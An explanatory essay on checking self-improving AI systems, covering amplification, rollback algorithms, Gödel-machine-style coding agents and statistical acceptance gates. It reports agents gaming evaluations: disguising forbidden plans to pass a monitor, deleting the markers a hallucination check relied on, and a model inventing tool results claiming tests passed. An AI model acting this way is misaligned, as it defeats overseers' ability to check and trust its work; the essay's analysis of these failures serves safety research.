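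The argument that this is safe works by induction. People can check the first version unaided because it is weak. If version n is trustworthy, a person working with many copies of it should be trustworthy too, and more capable than any one copy. If this team can train and check version n + 1 properly, that version is also trustworthy, and the argument repeats. Each team has to judge only a system somewhat weaker than itself, however capable the later versions become. In his essay on stable self-improvement, Christiano doubted that near-certainty was needed, and his argument here requires only a good reason to trust each step.

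Christiano and Amodei described the scheme as a form of indirect human supervision. They had explored it only preliminarily and expected later versions to use feedback from real people.

### Taking a vote among copies

The mistakes of combined copies also add up, like the risks in a series of changes. If one bad answer among ten spoils the team's decision, the team is less reliable than any one copy. A new version that learns to imitate the team perfectly will be just as unreliable as the team, and a team of its copies will be even less reliable.

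Christiano's remedy is reliability amplification, which combines several copies to get an answer more reliable than any one of them would give. In the simplest case, three copies answer each question and the majority wins. If each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when exactly two are wrong or all three are:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

When p is 1%, the result is about 0.03%. The table shows how often the team fails when it asks ten questions in each round.

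| Round | No voting, p starts at 1% | Votes of three, p starts at 1% | Votes of three, p starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 0.30% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 63% | 0.027% | 13% |
| 3 | 99.996% | 0.0002% | 39% |

In this example, voting keeps errors from growing only if the first version is wrong less than about 3.5% of the time. Above that rate, the ten questions add more errors than the votes remove.

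Voting helps far less when the copies' errors are correlated. Suppose half of each copy's 1% error rate comes from a shared flaw that makes all the copies fail together. The majority is then wrong about 0.5% of the time instead of 0.03%, and adding more copies cannot bring the rate below 0.5%. If the team's decision depends on ten such votes, it goes wrong about 5% of the time. Voting raises the error rate on questions that most copies get wrong. If each copy independently has a 60% chance of error, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time.

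A simple vote also needs a single right answer that the copies can recognise. Three good planners may propose three different good routes, so Christiano would have the copies discuss their proposals and then vote for every one they approve of. If 99 answers are good and one is bad, and the copies cannot tell them apart, discussion leaves the error rate at 1%. Long plans are harder still, because the other copies must understand a plan well enough to take over if its author fails. A copy with bad goals that is much cleverer than the rest may talk them into a mistake they cannot see. Discussion also takes time the copies could have spent on the problem.

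### Where the chain can break

The induction fails if the checker shares the flaw it is supposed to find. If version n has learned to value scans instead of deliveries, its copies will approve a successor that does the same. They may agree unanimously, and the foreman may take this as strong evidence that the successor is safe.

It also fails if the team cannot assess the successor. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine plans in which each AI agent helps people align the next. They set aside sabotage by the first agent, and cases where people know they have found no way to align the next one. They argue that honest, capable agents could still produce research that looks convincing but contains critical errors. Important parts of alignment research have no clear test of success, so people and agents may miss the same errors and wrongly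 conclude that the next agent is safe. A gate would then accept an unsafe successor with high confidence, and one such mistake is enough to break the chain.

### Automated researchers in 2026

AI systems have begun to do some of this work where clear tests exist. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

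Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor then checked the code, and the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests, without showing the agents the test questions. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so an agent had to improve on every test to score above zero. The program also rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general abilities.

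For all ten problems, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on another test the agents never knew about. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked towards only one test, the improvement did not carry over in this way, so variety in the tests seems to matter a great deal.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers addressed, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and picking the best of so many favours lucky scores. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

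In most of these experiments a strong model corrected a much weaker one, which is the easy direction. In one trial the slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 (they scored 156 and 158 on a general capability index). Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 data sets in about 60 hours. The best, with about 2,400 examples, brought the early version to 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The trial makes one step of the induction look more plausible, but the gap in ability was small, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was working towards the same audit that measured its success.

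A review of 1,601 attempts found that the agents cheated in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. In others, the agent built training data that imitated the tests or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. But Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cases of cheating, so the 2.4% leaves out any cheating that the model tends to overlook. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

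Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that existing tests can measure, where Bowkis and colleagues see the least danger. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when an AI works on a task for days, so testing each correction might take days instead of half an hour. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than ability.

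## Can a system keep the changes that pay and undo the rest?

A system can also make a change, watch what happens and undo it if the results disappoint, rather than have an adviser or earlier version judge it beforehand. The warehouse robot could run a new planner for a week and restore the old one if it delivered fewer orders. This doesn't protect against traps, but for other changes, putting up with a bad week may be easier than finding an adviser who understands the code.

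It can be hard to tell which change caused an improvement or a setback. By the time the effects of a robot's new planner are clear, the robot may have changed three other things, and the planner may have made some of those later changes better or worse.

### The success-story algorithm

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) proposed the success-story algorithm in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*. It keeps a change only if the system has earned reward faster since that change than since the surviving change before it. The time measured includes learning and testing, so a slow learning method lowers its own measured reward rate.

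The algorithm stores its records on a stack, a list in which entries go on and come off only at the top. Just before the system changes part of its program, it puts a copy of the old part on the stack. At occasional checkpoints, the algorithm adds a tag that records the time and the total reward so far, and records of later changes go on top of that tag.

Before adding a new tag, the algorithm compares the reward per step since the latest tag with the reward per step since the tag below. If there is no tag below, it uses the average since the system started. If the latest rate is higher, the algorithm keeps all the changes. Otherwise it restores the old parts saved above the latest tag, deletes that tag and repeats the comparison one level down. Changes made between two tags are therefore kept or undone together.

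Suppose the robot has earned 60 points in 100 steps, and made one change at step 40 and another at step 80, each just after a checkpoint.

| Counted from | Points | Steps | Points per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Change 1 (step 40) | 42 | 60 | 0.70 |
| Change 2 (step 80) | 13 | 20 | 0.65 |

The algorithm starts with change 2. Its rate of 0.65 is not higher than 0.70, so the algorithm undoes it. Change 1 stays, because 0.70 is higher than 0.60.

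The robot earned 29 points in the 40 steps between the two changes, or 0.725 a step, but only 0.65 a step after change 2. That drop justifies undoing change 2, even though 0.65 is above the robot's lifetime average. Comparing the rates in the table always gives the same result as comparing the periods before and after a change in this way.

The algorithm never sets the clock back, and the 13 points earned under change 2 still count in the record of change 1. Schmidhuber and colleagues intended this, because an early change may be valuable mainly for the later learning it makes possible. But a bad change's results can also count against a good change that came before it. Suppose change 2 had stopped the robot from earning anything, and the next checkpoint had come at step 110. The robot would have earned 29 points in the 70 steps since change 1 (0.41 per step), against 47 points in 110 steps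 over its whole life (0.43). Because 0.41 is below 0.43, the algorithm would undo change 1 as well as change 2.

### A guarantee about the past

After every check, the average reward per step since each surviving change is higher than the average since the surviving change before it, and the average since the earliest surviving change is higher than the lifetime average. This holds in any environment because the algorithm removes changes until it is true. In the worst case, no change survives.

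The rule doesn't show that the surviving changes caused the improvement. If orders get easier in January, a useless change made just beforehand gets a good record, and a short lucky stretch can have the same effect. If the warehouse gets busier and every route takes longer, the algorithm may remove a planner that was helping. The robot goes through each month only once, so it can't measure what it would have earned without the change.

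Past success also doesn't guarantee future success. Schmidhuber and colleagues say they assume that changes that have survived so far will remain useful, and they rely on this assumption only until the next check. They add that no method can guarantee steadily rising reward in every environment, and that nothing general can be said about how fast their system will improve.

In one experiment, a simulated agent had to find goals in a 23-by-23 maze. It could sense only whether the squares ahead, to its left and to its right were free. The agent searched for short programs that led to each goal, and after each success it raised the probability of the instructions that had worked. Over 40 rounds, the number of goals rose from four to seven.

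This way of learning could overshoot. Once the agent had found the shortest program for the fifth goal, its probabilities favoured that program so strongly that it struggled to find the sixth goal. When too little new reward came in, the success-story algorithm undid some of the changes to those probabilities, and the agent found the sixth goal sooner. When the agent carried its learning from one set of goals to the next, the whole run took about 873,000 steps with the algorithm and 1.82 million without it. At the end, 63 changes were still in force with the algorithm, compared with 996 without it. The learner also coped with all 95 learning rates that the researchers tried when it used the algorithm, but failed at many of them without it.

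The maze suits the method, because a computer can restore a table of probabilities exactly and nothing the agent does damages the maze.

Another version of the learner chooses when to check its changes. One of its instructions ends a series of changes and postpones the next check until the learner has received a certain number of further rewards. This can be useful because some changes take a long and unpredictable time to increase reward. But the learner can also delay the check on a bad change, as Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge. If a change cut off all reward, the check would never happen. Their design reduces this danger by keeping the probability of every instruction at 0.1% or more, so the learner can still by chance do something that earns a reward. The robot's owners could also set a deadline for each check.

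### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The success-story algorithm follows a single line of versions and can return to an old one only by discarding every later change. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps every working version and can start again from any of them. The system replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests.

The system begins with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands. The system changes this program, including its tools, its prompts and the order in which it does things, but never changes the model's weights.

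In each round, the system chooses a parent from its archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring but giving every agent some chance. The parent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes an improvement and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Poor versions therefore stay in the archive but have fewer descendants.

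The researchers used two sets of tasks. SWE-bench asks for repairs to existing Python projects, and Polyglot mostly asks for short programs in several languages. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, the best agent's score there had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the full Polyglot set, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, so part of its apparent gain didn't carry over to the full set. Much of the real gain came from ordinary engineering, such as replacing a few lines instead of a whole file, or making several attempts at a task and picking the best.

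The archive helped the system find better agents. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that rejected every drop in score would have ended that line. A version of the system without an archive, which always continued from its latest working agent, did worse because one bad change made all later ones harder. A version in which the original agent made all the changes also did worse, improving at first and then levelling off.

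Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, with strict time limits and restricted network access. The agents could rewrite their own code but not the archive or the procedure that chose parents. The archive recorded each change, so the researchers could trace it and return to an earlier version. They monitored the runs, did not use the agents for real work, and report no sign of malicious behaviour. However, no person had to approve a change before the system tested it and built on it.

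### An agent that defeated the check

In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in the language model. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote out a tool command and a made-up result, such as a report that all the tests had passed, without running anything.

To measure this, the researchers had the program write markers into the log whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model had been imitating a tool call. Each agent could score up to 2.0 on three tasks. The agents could not see the checking code and were instructed to leave the markers alone.

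One agent legitimately scored 1.67. It belonged to a line of agents that had learned to detect and remove invented tool calls. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, by removing the code that wrote the markers the check looked for. The model could then keep inventing results without the check detecting them.

Undoing changes that lower the score offers no protection in such a case, because the cheating raised the measured score. The success-story algorithm would have kept the change, and a gate that picked the highest score would have chosen the cheating agent over the honest one. The researchers found the trick and could identify the exact edit because they had kept the code of every version. They also found this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see the checking code. Hiding the code evidently helps, but this agent cheated successfully without seeing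 it.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the idea that agents that are better at coding tasks are also better at improving their own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Like an earlier algorithm by their co-author Schmidhuber, their remedy credits a change with the results that come after it.

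The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by the share of tests passed by its whole clade, the word the biologist Julian Huxley used for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose each agent takes 10 tests. Agent A passes 6 and its two children pass 3 each, while agent B passes 4 and its two children pass 7 each. A scores higher on its own, but its clade has passed 12 tests out of 30 and B's has passed 18, so the system would usually choose B as the next parent. The choice is partly random, so an agent with few results still gets an occasional chance.

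Wang and colleagues checked how well such ratings matched the score of each agent's best descendant. They compared their system with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with SICA, an earlier self-improving coding agent. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no match.

| Rating | Correlation on 60 SWE-bench tasks | Correlation on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score, in SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
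| Agent's own score, in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Clade's score, in the Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

To keep the comparison fair, the clade's score excluded the branch containing the best descendant. The advantage is large, but it depends on the agent having descendants. A new agent has none, so its clade's score is just its own score, and the method doesn't help a gate that must accept or reject the agent immediately.

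The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates building agents from testing them. It tests agents on one task at a time, so it can drop a poor one early, and it adds new agents more slowly as the archive grows. With the settings Wang and colleagues used, 800 tests allow for about 55 agents. At the end it picks the agent with the best cautious estimate of performance, so a single lucky pass is not enough for an agent to be chosen.

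Three systems started at 40% on the same 60 SWE-bench tasks, with up to 800 tests each. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, and SICA 50.0%, though SICA ran into repeated errors after 360 tests. The gap between the top two is only two tasks, which could easily be luck. The saving in computing time is more impressive. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231, although some of the saving comes from running more work in parallel. A longer Huxley-Gödel run on all 500 tasks raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the resulting agent scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its original ancestor and 39.6% for a leading human-designed agent with the same language model.

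Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew the true prospects of every clade could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. Their proof assumes that only the final agent matters and that each test is unaffected by what happened before it. The second assumption is realistic for coding tasks in a sandbox, but not for work in a warehouse, where a parcel crushed in one trial is still crushed in the next.

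### Where such systems stand in 2026

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent more evidence before it edits itself. Agents in the earlier systems typically study one failed attempt at one task, but here an agent may also compare its attempts at several tasks, or its own attempt with that of an agent from another line. On 60 Polyglot tasks, with the same starting agent and 200 tests each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9%, and the Mendel Gödel Machine raised it to 93.2%.

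Liu and colleagues then tested the finished agents on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the search had not used. The agent from the new system scored 26.7%, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent. The agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 13.3%, so a long series of measured improvements had produced an agent slightly worse than the original on this benchmark. They were able to do only a few independent runs, so these results may not be typical.

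These systems still do not change the language model itself, and it is less clear that they get better at improving themselves than that they get better at coding. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine to other kinds of work, such as grading mathematics, and lets the agents edit the procedure that produces the changes. It claims that the system improves "its own ability to improve". *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the main experiments kept the tasks, the selection of agents and the evaluation fixed.

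A direct test would give an old and a new improver the same starting point and compare what they build. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes one such test in a system named AIDE². An agent discovered by the system and one designed by people each served as the improver in three runs. They finished at 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show which was the better improver. The paper also notes that comparing a changing improver with a frozen one, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers did, shows that adapting is useful but not that the improver itself has improved.

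Building a good agent from scratch is also still difficult. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), only 5 of 39 AI agent configurations built an agent that beat the average human-made one. The organisers report whether they detected cheating in each run.

### When undoing works

Undoing a change protects a system if the harm shows in the score, if it shows in time, and if the old state can be restored. A slow fault in the robot can violate all three conditions.

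Suppose the robot earns 1 point a day. On day 100 it makes change A, which drops a battery maintenance routine and saves enough time to earn 1.1 points a day. On day 200 it makes change B, a better planner that raises this to 1.2 points. On day 300 the neglected batteries fail, and the robot stops earning points. The success-story algorithm runs a check on day 320.

| Counted from | Points | Days | Points per day |
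|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 330 | 320 | 1.03 |
| Change A (day 100) | 230 | 220 | 1.05 |
| Change B (day 200) | 120 | 120 | 1.00 |

The algorithm undoes B, the good planner, and keeps A, which caused the failure. If the robot still earns nothing by day 340, A's rate will have fallen to 0.96, just below the lifetime average of 0.97. The next check will then restore the maintenance routine, but the routine can't revive dead batteries.

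An archive of versions would let the owners recover the planner. To save the batteries, they would have needed a score that included battery wear. That score would have counted against change A within days instead of after 200 days. Checking the number of deliveries more often would not have helped, because that number kept rising until day 300.

The owners must also keep the old versions where the new one can't alter them. A robot that can edit its own stack may erase the saved copies, by accident or because doing so serves its new goal. Then even a fault that shows at once may be permanent. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its archive outside the agents' control. Liu and colleagues warn that outside a sandbox, an agent with access to working systems or external storage could spread changes that are hard to trace or reverse. Restoring the agent's old code would not remove those changes.

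## Can statistical tests take the place of proof?

Keeping the changes that raise the score works only if the score is reliable. A test on a limited number of tasks measures the true score with some error, which can be larger than the difference the gate is meant to detect. A statistical gate needs enough orders to test on, but no axioms about the warehouse. It can't provide certainty about each change, but its designers can limit how often it makes mistakes.

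### Why a higher score is not enough

The simplest gate accepts any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. Suppose the robot's planner delivers 80% of orders on time and a candidate would deliver 78%. If the gate tests each planner on 100 different orders, the candidate scores higher about one time in three. When that happens, the robot adopts the worse planner, and the next candidate has to beat only that one.

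Trying many candidates makes the problem worse. If twenty candidates are all as good as the incumbent, the best of them will score about 87% on average, and the gate will accept it as a 7-point improvement. A system that writes hundreds of candidates will eventually produce one that passes by luck, even if none of them is better than the incumbent.

Testing every candidate on the same 100 orders creates a different problem, because the system learns which orders its planner failed and writes the next planner to handle them. This raises the measured score but may not raise the true score. It may partly explain why the Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent did worse on the full set than on the tasks that guided the search.

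### Testing a change before trying it

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a reinforcement learning algorithm that checks new policies before returning them. The user chooses a minimum performance and a small probability δ, such as 5%. The algorithm either returns a new policy or reports that it found none. The chance that it returns a policy that performs below the minimum is at most δ.

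The gate can estimate how well a new policy would do without running it, by reweighting records of the old one. Suppose the old planner sent the robot down aisle seven on 20% of trips and the new one would do so on 60%. Each recorded trip down aisle seven then counts three times (60/20), and every other trip counts half (40/80). The weighted average of the trips' results estimates how well the new planner would have done. This is useful when a bad trial could break something. But if the old planner never used an aisle, the records contain no trips down it, so the estimate leaves out anything the new planner would gain by using it.

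To allow for luck, the algorithm calculates a lower confidence bound, which the true performance meets or exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ. The policy passes if this bound is at or above the minimum. Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to calculate it. The strictest makes no assumption about the shape of the data. In simulations that allowed errors 5% of the time, it made none in 100,000 trials, so it was far more cautious than necessary. The other two need less data but rely on approximations and may exceed the permitted error rate.

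If the algorithm tested two policies on the same data and returned whichever passed, its chance of a mistake could be as high as 2δ, and each further policy would raise that limit. The algorithm therefore uses a fifth of the data to choose one candidate and saves the rest for a single test of that candidate.

This guarantee covers one change. The paper also describes a version that repeats the process, and originally gave 2δ as the upper limit on the risk over k rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. With δ at 5%, the limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds, where it guarantees nothing. The actual risk may be lower, but a system that keeps changing itself needs a limit on the total risk across all its changes.

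### Slow decline through approved updates

Medical regulators face the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval. In 2019 it proposed that a company could agree on a checking procedure with the agency in advance, then release any update that passed, without asking for approval again. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies what that procedure should be.

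Requiring every update to improve every measure of performance would block many useful updates. Software that detects a disease has at least two scores: its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. Feng and colleagues call an update acceptable if it improves at least one score and worsens no other by more than a small margin.

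The margin can lead to a problem known in drug trials as bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, a long series of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the first. Similarly, a robot that allows each new planner to be 1% slower than the last could lose 40% of its speed in 50 changes.

In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one score and 1.25 points better on the other, and the scores swapped roles each time. Every update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but two in a row made both scores worse. The table shows the average results of 50 runs with different approval rules.

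| Approval rule | Final specificity | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.7% | 78.8% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.9% | 71.5% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 78.1% | 77.8% |

Comparing proposals only with the first version worked well here, but it doesn't protect later gains. In another simulation, the proposals improved for a while, then alternately declined and improved. Specificity finished at 74.9% when the gate compared each proposal only with the first version, and at 79.9% when it compared each one with every approved version.

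The rule in the last row also limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of 15 steps. Each test uses part of an allowance, which becomes available again when the test leaves the window. Otherwise, too little would remain for later tests. The rule also slows down good updates. When every proposal was a real 4-point improvement, specificity averaged 75.3% over the whole period under this rule, compared with 79.0% when the gate approved everything.

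### Statistical Gödel machines

*SGM*, by Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), applied these methods to self-modification in a design called the Statistical Gödel Machine. Like the original Gödel machine, it accepts only improvements, with no margin for small losses, but it requires statistical evidence instead of a proof. Wu, Yin and colleagues revised the paper heavily in September 2026.

The gate first screens each candidate on a few tasks, to avoid spending effort on hopeless ones. If a candidate looks promising, the gate starts a confirmation test:

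1. It freezes the candidate and the incumbent, so that neither can change during the test.
2. It reserves part of the error budget. This part is the level of the test, the highest permitted chance of accepting the candidate if it is no better than the incumbent.
3. It draws fresh test data.
4. It accepts the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough for that level. Otherwise the incumbent stays, and the reserved part of the budget is still spent.

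The screening results do not count as evidence, because they can be misleading. In an experiment in the 2025 version, a change to the training of an image classifier looked 2.9 points better in four short training runs, then turned out 4.0 points worse in twelve longer ones. The length of the runs may explain part of the reversal, but a gate that relied on the screening results would have adopted the change.

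If the total budget is δ, the gate can run the kth confirmation test at a level of δ/(k(k + 1)). With δ at 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth about 0.045%.

The proof that the total risk stays below δ uses the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances. Whatever happened in earlier tests, the chance of a false acceptance in test k is at most its level, because the gate fixed the candidate before it drew the data. Therefore:

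chance of any false acceptance ≤ δ/(1 × 2) + δ/(2 × 3) + δ/(3 × 4) + …

Each term δ/(k(k + 1)) equals δ/k − δ/(k + 1). In the sum of the first n terms, everything cancels except δ − δ/(n + 1), which is less than δ for every n.

The argument doesn't require the tests to be independent, and the system may use everything it learned from earlier tests to design the next candidate. But each test must actually have its stated level. If the foreman's test track has a defect that makes bad planners look good, the levels and their total are wrong.

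When the levels are right, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every accepted change is a real improvement. The true score then rises with each accepted change, which rules out bio-creep.

### How many trials a small improvement needs

A gate that never accepted anything would also stay within its error budget, so its power matters too. Suppose the gate runs both planners on each order, perhaps in simulation. It records +1 if only the candidate delivers on time, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 if both or neither do. The average of these scores estimates the candidate's gain.

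Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far luck can push this estimate. For n paired tests, the chance that the average exceeds the true gain by x or more is at most e^(−nx²/2). To keep the chance of a false acceptance at or below a level α, the gate should therefore accept only if the average is above √(2 ln(1/α)/n). The same inequality limits bad luck. If the gate should miss a candidate with true gain g no more than a fraction β of the time, the number of paired tests it needs is:

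n = 2 × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))² / g²

At 90% power, β is 10%. The table assumes a total budget of 5%.

| Confirmation test | Level | Paired tests for a 2-point gain | Paired tests for a 10-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 59,000 | 2,400 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 92,000 | 3,700 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 126,000 | 5,000 |

The number of trials needed grows only logarithmically as the level gets stricter, so the hundredth test needs about twice as many trials as the first, although its level is some 5,000 times stricter. The size of the gain matters much more, since halving it quadruples the number of trials. A warehouse with 1,000 orders a day would need about two months of orders to confirm its first 2-point gain.

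Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, so the gate can often use fewer tests than it requires. If the two planners get different results on only 10% of orders, the gate can compare their wins on those orders and ignore the rest. By the usual approximation, it then needs about 2,600 paired tests for the first 2-point gain. But if each test means training two neural networks from scratch, even 2,600 is usually too many.

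### Evidence as winnings from a bet

The formula fixes the number of trials in advance. A foreman who checks the results every evening and stops as soon as they seem good enough will accept bad candidates more often than the error level allows, because each check is another chance for a bad candidate to pass by luck.

A test based on e-values avoids this by treating the evidence as winnings from a series of bets. The gate starts with an imaginary $1 and, before each trial, stakes, say, 20% of its money on the candidate. If no trial ends in a tie, the money grows by 20% after each win and shrinks by 20% after each loss. The gate accepts the candidate once the money reaches 1/α. At a significance level of 5%, that is $20, which seventeen wins in a row would be enough to reach.

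If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, every bet is fair at best, so no way of betting or stopping can make the average final sum more than $1. The chance that the money ever reaches $20 is therefore at most 5%. If it were higher, a gambler who stopped at $20 would finish with more than 5% × $20, or $1, on average. The 5% limit holds however often the foreman looks at the results.

The gate may change its stake from trial to trial, as long as each stake is set before the result is known. A poorly chosen stake doesn't make false acceptances more likely, but it can keep the gate from accepting good candidates. With a 20% stake, one win and one loss turn $1 into $0.96. At that stake, the gate's money tends to shrink slightly even when a candidate wins 55% of trials, which makes it 10 points better than the incumbent. Wu and colleagues calculated how often the gate would accept this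 candidate if it checked the total after 32, 128 and 512 trials and stopped after the last check.

| Level | Accepted with a 20% stake | Most that any test with 512 trials could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| 2.5% (1st test) | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 0.045% (10th test) | 4.6% | 14.6% |

A better betting method would help, but by the tenth test even the best possible one would usually miss this candidate unless the gate ran more trials.

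The money also has to start again at $1 for each candidate, as it does in the revision. In the 2025 version it carried over, so the winnings from a good candidate could help a bad one reach the threshold.

### What the experiments support

In one of the revision's experiments, a program that calculates integrals repeatedly changed how finely it divided the interval. A gate that relied on screening alone made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of runs. A gate with confirmation tests and an overall budget made none in 2,000 runs, but used about 8.9 times as many evaluations. A gate that tested each change separately, with no overall budget, also made none. The experiment therefore supports confirming changes on fresh data, but gives little evidence about the value of the budget.

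A simulation with artificial candidates did show a difference. Over 40 rounds, separate tests at the 5% level led to a false acceptance in between 3.35% and 3.95% of runs, and the overall budget reduced this to 0.2% or less. Almost all the mistakes it prevented were changes that made no difference. When the best candidates offered a 10-point gain, the budget also cut the number of good changes accepted per run from 1.30 to 0.32. With 25-point gains, it reduced that number by only about 6%. Losing three-quarters of the improvements to avoid harmless mistakes isn't worthwhile unless some of the mistakes could have been serious.

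Wu and colleagues also tried the gate on an image classifier for ImageNet-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories. They decided in advance to allow two attempts, and the gate accepted one change and refused the other. The gate drew its test pictures at random from a fixed pool, so the guarantee covers performance on that pool and not on new pictures.

The revision no longer counts several acceptances from the 2025 version as certified. These include a gain of just over 2 points on CIFAR-10, another image dataset, measured over 25 to 30 pairs of training runs, and a large gain in a simulated moon landing, measured over 19 pairs. In both cases the lower bounds in the revised graphs are below zero, so the evidence was too weak for the tests shown. The revision also treats a 40-round learning run as exploratory.

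The main result of the 2025 version, a 5.5-point gain on the harder CIFAR-100 from 30 pairs, has the same weakness. If accuracy can lie anywhere between 0% and 100%, Hoeffding's inequality requires a measured gain of 39 points from 30 pairs, even if the gate used its whole 10% budget on that one test. The change may well have been an improvement, but 30 pairs are too few to certify it this way.

### Limiting the share of bad updates

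Limiting the chance of even one mistake makes sense when a single mistake could be permanent. If the owners can repair mistakes, it may be enough for most accepted changes to be good. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, a gate that limits the expected share of accepted updates that lose at least a given number of points. It is for agents that rewrite their prompts, memory and workflow but not the weights of their language model.

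TRUST starts with a budget q for the expected share of accepted updates that are bad, and uses part of what remains in every round. If it uses an amount c and has already accepted R updates, it tests the next candidate at the level c × (R + 1), up to a fixed maximum. A bad update accepted in this round adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the final share, because at least R + 1 updates will have been accepted by the end. The test accepts a bad candidate with a probability of at most c × (R + 1), so the round adds at most c to the expected share. The amounts used total at most q, so the expected share is also at most q.

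Past acceptances therefore make later tests easier to pass. The experiments used a budget of 30% over 30 rounds, or one percentage point per round if the gate divides it equally. Before any acceptance, a candidate is tested at a level of 1%, so the imaginary money must reach $100. After four acceptances, the same percentage point allows a level of 5%, and the money only has to reach $20. A language model can give promising candidates a larger share of the budget, as long as it sets the share before the test begins. The guarantee holds even if the model's predictions are poor.

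Tolerating small losses also makes the gate easier to pass. In the experiments, only updates that lost 10 points or more counted as bad, so a candidate needed only enough evidence that it was less than 10 points worse. A candidate with a real 2-point gain is 12 points above that limit. By the formula above, passing at the 2.5% level would then require about 1,600 paired tests instead of 59,000.

This tolerance brings back the danger of bio-creep. TRUST compares each candidate only with the current incumbent, as the worst rule in Feng and colleagues' first simulation did. If ten accepted updates each lost 9 points, none would count as bad, although the total loss would be 90 points.

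TRUST draws its test tasks from the same pool in every round. To allow for this reuse, it requires stronger results on tasks it has used before. With the settings in the experiments, the guarantee assumes that reuse makes an unacceptable candidate look at most 2 points better than the 10-point limit. Gao and colleagues offer no way to test this assumption. The gap of more than 7 points in the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot scores suggests that it could be false for a system that studies its failures closely.

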